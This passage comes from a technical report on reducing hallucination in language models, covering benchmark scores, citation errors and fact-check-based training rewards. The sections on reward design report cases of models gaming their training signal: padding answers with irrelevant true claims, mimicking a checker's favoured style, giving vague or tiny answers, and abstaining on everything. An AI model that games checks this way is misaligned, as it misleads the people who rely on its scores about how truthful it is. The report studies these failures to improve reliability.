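| Muse Wonder Full | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% | 23.3% |
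| Muse Wonder | 95.1% | 0.89 | 10.0% | 23.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 92.8% | 0.74 | 9.4% | 18.3% |
| Qwen4 Max | 91.2% | 0.36 | 9.4% | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% | 5.0% |

The best system met 94.4% of the criteria but earned only about a fifth of the available credit. If a document had to meet 57 criteria and had an independent 94.4% chance of meeting each, it would meet all of them less than 4% of the time. The actual score is much higher, so the failures must be concentrated in some of the tasks, much like errors in long runs.

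Hallucination accounts for few of the failures of OpenAI's models. GPT-6.2 Astra had 0.06 material hallucinations per task, or about seven in 120 tasks, so hallucinations can have spoiled at most seven documents. Most of its other documents failed because they missed at least one criterion. By contrast, Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria, more than any other model among the top 15, but it also hallucinated the most, averaging 1.68 material hallucinations per task, and scored 8.9%.

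Vals AI warns that its results aren't comparable with those of Artificial Analysis, because the companies use different judges and different programs to run the models. A rough calculation still suggests that the hallucination check explains much of the gap for the Muse models. If Muse Wonder Full's hallucinations were spread randomly across tasks, e^−0.62, or 54%, of its documents would contain none. The check would then lower a score of 24% to 13%, close to the two published figures. The same calculation works for Muse Wonder, Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.2 Astra, but not for Qwen4 Max or Claude Fable 5.2, so other differences between the tests must matter too.

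Higher effort settings did not reduce hallucination. When Artificial Analysis raised GPT-6.2 Astra's effort setting from medium to the maximum, its score rose from 8.1% to 15.0%, and its material hallucinations rose from 0.03 to 0.06 per task. For Claude Fable 5.2, the same change raised the cost from $9.67 to $39.84 per task, the score from 6.4% to 7.2%, and material hallucinations from 0.56 to 0.75 per task. Astra's increase was only three or four hallucinations across all the tasks, so it may be due to chance. Even so, developers shouldn't rely on a higher effort setting as a substitute for a checker.

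### Citations in research reports

A research agent may read a page early in its run, write a note about it, and cite the page much later, relying on the note. A citation in the finished report can be wrong because the source doesn't exist, the agent misread it, or the note changed the source's meaning.

Scores for long reports don't necessarily reflect such failures. In AA-Briefcase, the judges who apply the grading criteria see the submitted document but not the files it cites. Artificial Analysis instructs them to judge whether citations are "present, specific, and well-formed", not whether the sources support the claims. A precise citation could therefore pass even if the cited page contradicts the claim.

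HalluHard provides some of the best evidence on whether cited sources support the text, although its answers are much shorter than a typical research report. At the rates that Fan and colleagues measured on research questions, a 60-citation report by Claude Opus 4.5 with search would contain four citations to a wrong or invented source and 14 that misreport a real one. A report by GPT-5.2-thinking would contain four and 28. Current agents would probably do better, but these proportions suggest that a tool that only confirms that each source exists would miss most of the bad citations.

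It is less clear whether more searching helps. Search made invented sources much rarer in HalluHard, but that test only compared models with and without search, so it doesn't show whether an agent that has already searched many times benefits from searching again. More searches can find a better source, but they also give the agent more pages to summarise and more claims to cite.

Rereading the sources at the end may be a better use of the same computation. If each citation needs 1,500 tokens, checking 60 takes 90,000 tokens of reading. This is modest for a long run, given that Claude Fable 5 wrote about 117,000 tokens per task in the first version of the legal test. A checker with the same error rates as the frontier model that Hobbs and Hinson tested in that role would flag about 14 of Opus's 18 faulty citations and nine of its 42 sound ones. Most of the flags would be right because faulty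 citations are so common, and an editor would have to reread 23 passages instead of 60.

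## Training models on automated fact checks

A developer can use a checker's verdicts as training data, so that the model makes fewer errors before any loop runs. The model writes several answers to each question, a checker scores them against evidence, and training adjusts the weights to make the higher-scoring answers more likely. Most of the checking then happens once, during training, instead of on every request. But the model learns anything that raises its score, including habits that don't make it more truthful.

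### Learning from pairs of answers

An early version of this method comes from Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. They had a small Llama model write ten short biographies of each of 296 people, and used FActScore to measure the share of claims that Wikipedia supported. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, and in each pair the one with the higher score counted as the preferred text. The researchers then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which lowers this loss for each pair:

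**loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b))])**

Here a is the preferred text and b is the other. The model being trained gives them probabilities π(a) and π(b), and the original model gave them π₀(a) and π₀(b). The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to the original. The loss falls as the ratio π(a)/π₀(a) grows relative to π(b)/π₀(b).

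When writing biographies, the trained Llama 2 model got 10.5% of claims wrong, compared with 25% for Meta's chat version. In answers to medical questions, the rates were 22% and 36%. The trained model's biographies had fewer false claims on average (2.0 instead of 6.4), but also slightly fewer true ones (17 instead of 19).

Tian and colleagues also tried scoring claims without outside evidence. They turned each claim into a question, had a model answer it 20 times, and measured the model's confidence by how often it gave the most common answer. For Llama 1's medical answers, training on these scores raised the share of correct claims only from 63.0% to 64.2%, while training on checks against Wikipedia raised it to 70.7%. Outside evidence therefore worked better in training, as it did in revision.

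Because FActScore both chose the preferred texts and measured the result, the model might have learned to satisfy FActScore without becoming more accurate. To test this, Tian and colleagues had people check the answers:

| Llama 1's correct claims | FActScore, before → after | People, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biographies | 66.9% → 92.1% | 58.2% → 84.6% |
| Medical answers | 53.4% → 80.6% | 66.2% → 83.8% |

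People found the full gain in the biographies, but only about two-thirds of it in the medical answers.

### A reward for answers without errors

The pairs come from the model as it was before training, so they become less representative as the model changes. Online reinforcement learning avoids this by sampling new answers throughout training. In GRPO, the algorithm behind most of the work below, the model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and the program compares each answer's reward with the others:

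**advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation**

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used the simplest possible reward. For each training prompt, they saved up to ten web pages. A keyword search picks the eight passages most relevant to the model's answer, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, looks for contradictions between the passages and the answer. The reward is 0 if it finds any and 1 otherwise. They compared this with DPO and with a reward based on VeriScore, which measures the share of an answer's claims that search results support. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, in percent:

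| Training | False claims in biographies | Wrong answers on PopQA | AlpacaEval score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.2 | 71.2 | 54.7 |
| DPO | 66.9 | 65.2 | 53.0 |
| Reward for share of supported claims | 51.7 | 43.6 | 42.2 |
| Reward for no contradictions | 45.8 | 26.8 | 53.9 |

PopQA is a set of short factual questions, and AlpacaEval measures how often a model judge prefers an answer to a reference answer. The binary reward removed the most errors and hardly changed the AlpacaEval score. The average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6. Almost all the claims the model learned to leave out were false, which is much better than run-time checkers usually do when they delete claims.

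This reward gives the model no direct reason to include detail. Suppose an answer makes ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true. It has a 60% chance of containing no errors. Adding a claim that is 80% likely to be true lowers the chance to 48%, and the reward is no higher if the claim turns out to be right. What protects detail is a penalty, also common in other methods, for moving away from the original model:

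**objective = reward − β × divergence from the original model**

In tests by Chen, Asai and colleagues, one model learned to write very short, uninformative answers when the penalty weight β was 0.001. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. A developer who copies the reward but not the penalty could get a model that makes few errors because it provides little information.

The reward also penalizes a false claim only if the retrieved passages contradict it. The invented detail about Marie Curie keeping her medal in a drawer would earn full reward, because no page mentions where she kept it. Requiring support for every claim would penalize that detail, but it would also penalize true claims whenever the search missed the right page.

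### How a model can raise its score without becoming more truthful

Long answers from reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, were a particular problem in early 2025. On six benchmarks, search results supported 44.7% of the claims by DeepSeek-R1, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without such reasoning. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, suspected that training for reasoning had concentrated on maths and code. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason about facts, using a reward with three parts:

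**reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × W**

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number of those claims that search results support. W is 1 if a model judge prefers the answer to one by the original model, and 0 otherwise. The first part rewards precision, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance. The researchers cut the time for VeriScore's checks from two minutes per answer to under five seconds, which made it practical to check every answer during training.

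Removing parts of the reward showed how a model can exploit it:

| Parts of the reward | Supported claims | Supported claims per answer | Wins against the original model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with much weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

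The version with the highest precision also lost the most comparisons with the original model. It had learned to add true but general statements that didn't help answer the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early experiment replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Neither precision nor a count of true claims detects this, and a loop that revises an answer until it passes a checker could have the same problem.

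Chen, Asai and colleagues found related forms of gaming when they changed their own reward. When they rewarded the share of claims without a contradiction, the model's statements became less relevant. When the checker gave a factuality rating from 0 to 10 instead of a pass or fail, the model learned the writing style that the checker rated highly. In one of their examples, a model trained on VeriScore replaced specific advice with vague statements that were easy to support, although they didn't count how often this happened.

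One possible defence is to trust some verdicts more than others. *FARCA* (2026) measures how much a verdict changes when the most relevant sentences of evidence are removed. If it hardly changes, the checker probably relied on the wording of the claim, so the verdict counts for less in training. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) instead extends checking to the reasoning and rewards each step that the evidence supports. A model can still get this reward by choosing well-supported steps that don't matter.

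#### An attempt to reproduce the gains

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reports the first independent attempt to reproduce five such training methods, including the three-part reward, and none reproduced in full. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with each method and tested every version the same way, they found no substantial improvement over the original model. The share of supported claims in biographies was 34.2% after training with the three-part reward, compared with 35.1% before.

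This doesn't refute the original result, because the reproduction used about a tenth of the training steps and trained only a small set of added weights. But it suggests that the gains are hard to get with a small training run. The reproduction also didn't include the binary reward.

The study's clearest case of gaming came from FAITH, a method that rewards short answers matching a reference. The model trained with it had the highest precision of all the versions, 37.4%, but its biographies contained an average of only 0.6 claims, so it was almost useless for writing them.

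The evidence that the three-part reward causes irrelevant padding is weaker. The researchers showed that the reward rises with the number of true but irrelevant claims, and found such claims in 36% of the biographies by the model trained with it. But the rate was between 36% and 46% for every version that wrote at length, so they can't attribute the padding to this reward.

Changing the evidence used for checking had a larger effect on measured precision than changing the training. Checking biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search lowered precision by about 20 points. A developer could easily mistake a higher score from a different checker for an improvement in the model.

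### Rewards for abstaining

A reward for correct answers alone encourages guessing for the same reason that an accuracy benchmark does. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared such a reward with a three-way one that gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B without retrieval, averaged over four sets of questions:

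| Training | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Reward for correctness alone | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

When rewarded only for correctness, the model learned to answer everything. Its correct answers rose by 4.6 points and its wrong answers by 10.2 points. With the three-way reward, the model gave almost as many correct answers as before training and fewer than half as many wrong ones.

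The difference arises because GRPO compares responses within a group. If a group contains only abstentions and wrong answers, a reward for correctness gives them all the same score, so training does not favor abstaining. Under the three-way reward, the group mean is negative whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones, which gives abstentions a positive advantage. When correct answers outnumber wrong ones, training makes abstentions less likely.

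The size of the reward for abstaining sets the confidence at which answering becomes worthwhile. If that reward is a, and a wrong answer scores −1, answering is the better choice when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + a)/2. Wei, Yang and colleagues tried three values on CRAG, a benchmark that supplies retrieved documents:

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
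| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 reduced wrong answers by 3.6 points and correct ones by 6.1, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 1.7 times as much harm as a correct one does good. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that a moderate reward for abstaining can reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a much lower reward for refusing. It gives 1 for a correct short answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer, which favours guessing whenever the chance of being right is above 10%.

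The binary reward, by contrast, favors abstaining, because an abstention can't contradict the evidence and always earns 1. Only the penalty for moving away from the original model keeps the model answering. On PopQA, Qwen3-8B learned to decline 55.2% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When the researchers made it guess on every question, it scored 20.6%, about the same as before training, so it hadn't forgotten the answers.

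#### When a model abstains too much

An abstention reward can also cause a model to stop answering. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an "abstention trap" in training with the three-way reward. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so the model becomes more likely to abstain on everything. Once every response in every group is an abstention, the rewards are equal and learning stops.

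*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) places abstention rewards in a wider class of rewards that accept one kind of answer without checking it. In its main example, a model judges whether a program has a bug. If the model answers "buggy", it must supply an input that makes the program fail, but it can earn a reward for "correct" whenever the tests miss the bug. An abstention reward has the same gap, since the grader usually doesn't check whether the model could have answered.

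KARL adds such a check. If any answer in the group is correct, abstaining scores −1, and if none is, it scores 1. Training also begins with a stage that mostly rewards correct answers. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Correctness alone | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
| Three-way reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
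| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

Gao, Huang and colleagues call KARL's balance superior, but it beats the three-way reward only if a wrong answer does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a correct one does good, because KARL had 7.8 points more correct answers and 5.2 points more wrong ones. Its check can also count lucky guesses as knowledge. A model that is right 10% of the time has a 57% chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts, and KARL would then penalise it for abstaining.

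*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the abstention reward according to how much the sampled answers agree. This beat the fixed three-way reward on 17 of 31 datasets, barely more than half.

### Training a model to check its own draft

*Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriFY, a method that teaches a model a procedure instead of rewarding its final answer. The model drafts an answer, writes a question that probes it, answers that question, and then answers the original question again. If the two answers to the original question conflict, the model abstains. This resembles Chain-of-Verification, but the trained model completes all these steps in a single response.

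The researchers built the training examples by having each model answer trivia questions, while a larger model wrote the probing questions and judged consistency. They kept only examples in which a correct draft passed the check or a wrong one failed it. Some examples therefore contain false answers, which the model might learn to repeat. VeriFY leaves those answers in the text but excludes them from the training loss, so the model learns to respond to a false draft without learning to write it.

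Altinisik and colleagues report that VeriFY cut hallucination by 9.7% to 53.3%, with a loss of 0.4% to 5.7% in recall, the share of questions the model knows and still answers. Their detailed results on TriviaQA show larger changes in both. Across eight models and two ways of excluding false answers, wrong answers fell by 32% to 76%, and the models declined between 5.7% and 15% of the questions they had answered correctly before. For Gemma 2 9B, VeriFY compared with two alternatives as follows:

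| Version | Correct | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 77.0% | 22.0% |
| Trained to abstain where it had been wrong | 64.3% | 6.9% |
| Abstains if repeated answers disagree | 74.0% | 11.3% |
| VeriFY | 74.7% | 10.0% |

VeriFY was only slightly better than sampling answers repeatedly, but it doesn't need the extra samples. Its advantage over sampling was much larger for some of the small models, which often failed to judge consistency reliably.

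The finished model checks its answers without outside evidence, so it won't catch an error that it makes consistently. After VeriFY training, Gemma 2 9B was still wrong in 44% of the answers it gave on HotpotQA, which the training didn't cover. The training examples also have to come from a similar model. When Gemma 2 9B was trained on examples from Qwen2.5-7B, it abstained on only 1.5% of questions.

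### Fewer errors for a loop to catch

Training can change how much a loop appears to help. Wei, Yang and colleagues tested every version with and without retrieval, which gives these rates of wrong answers, averaged over the four sets of questions:

| Model and training | No retrieval | Retrieval | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 61.4% | 46.5% | −14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, correctness alone | 70.6% | 50.1% | −20.5 |
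| Qwen2.5-7B, three-way reward | 12.9% | 14.6% | +1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 53.1% | 54.1% | +1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, correctness alone | 63.3% | 47.7% | −15.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, three-way reward | 20.5% | 18.8% | −1.7 |

With the original Qwen model, retrieval prevented many wrong answers. After training with the three-way reward, retrieval no longer prevented any, but it raised the share of correct answers from 18.6% to 37.6%, mostly by turning abstentions into correct answers.

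Training also reduces the gain from feedback. If it lowers the error rate from 30% to 10%, one round with the "good outside checker" from the discussion of revision removes 2.4 percentage points instead of 11.2. This assumes that the checker catches the same share of errors as before, which is optimistic if the developer also used it in training. The errors that remain after training will tend to be ones that the checker accepts, so the loop needs a different checker, preferably one that uses different evidence.

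In Hu and colleagues' test, error rates differed about fifteenfold between the model configurations. A developer who changes the model should therefore rerun the whole comparison, including the version without feedback, before adopting the loop.
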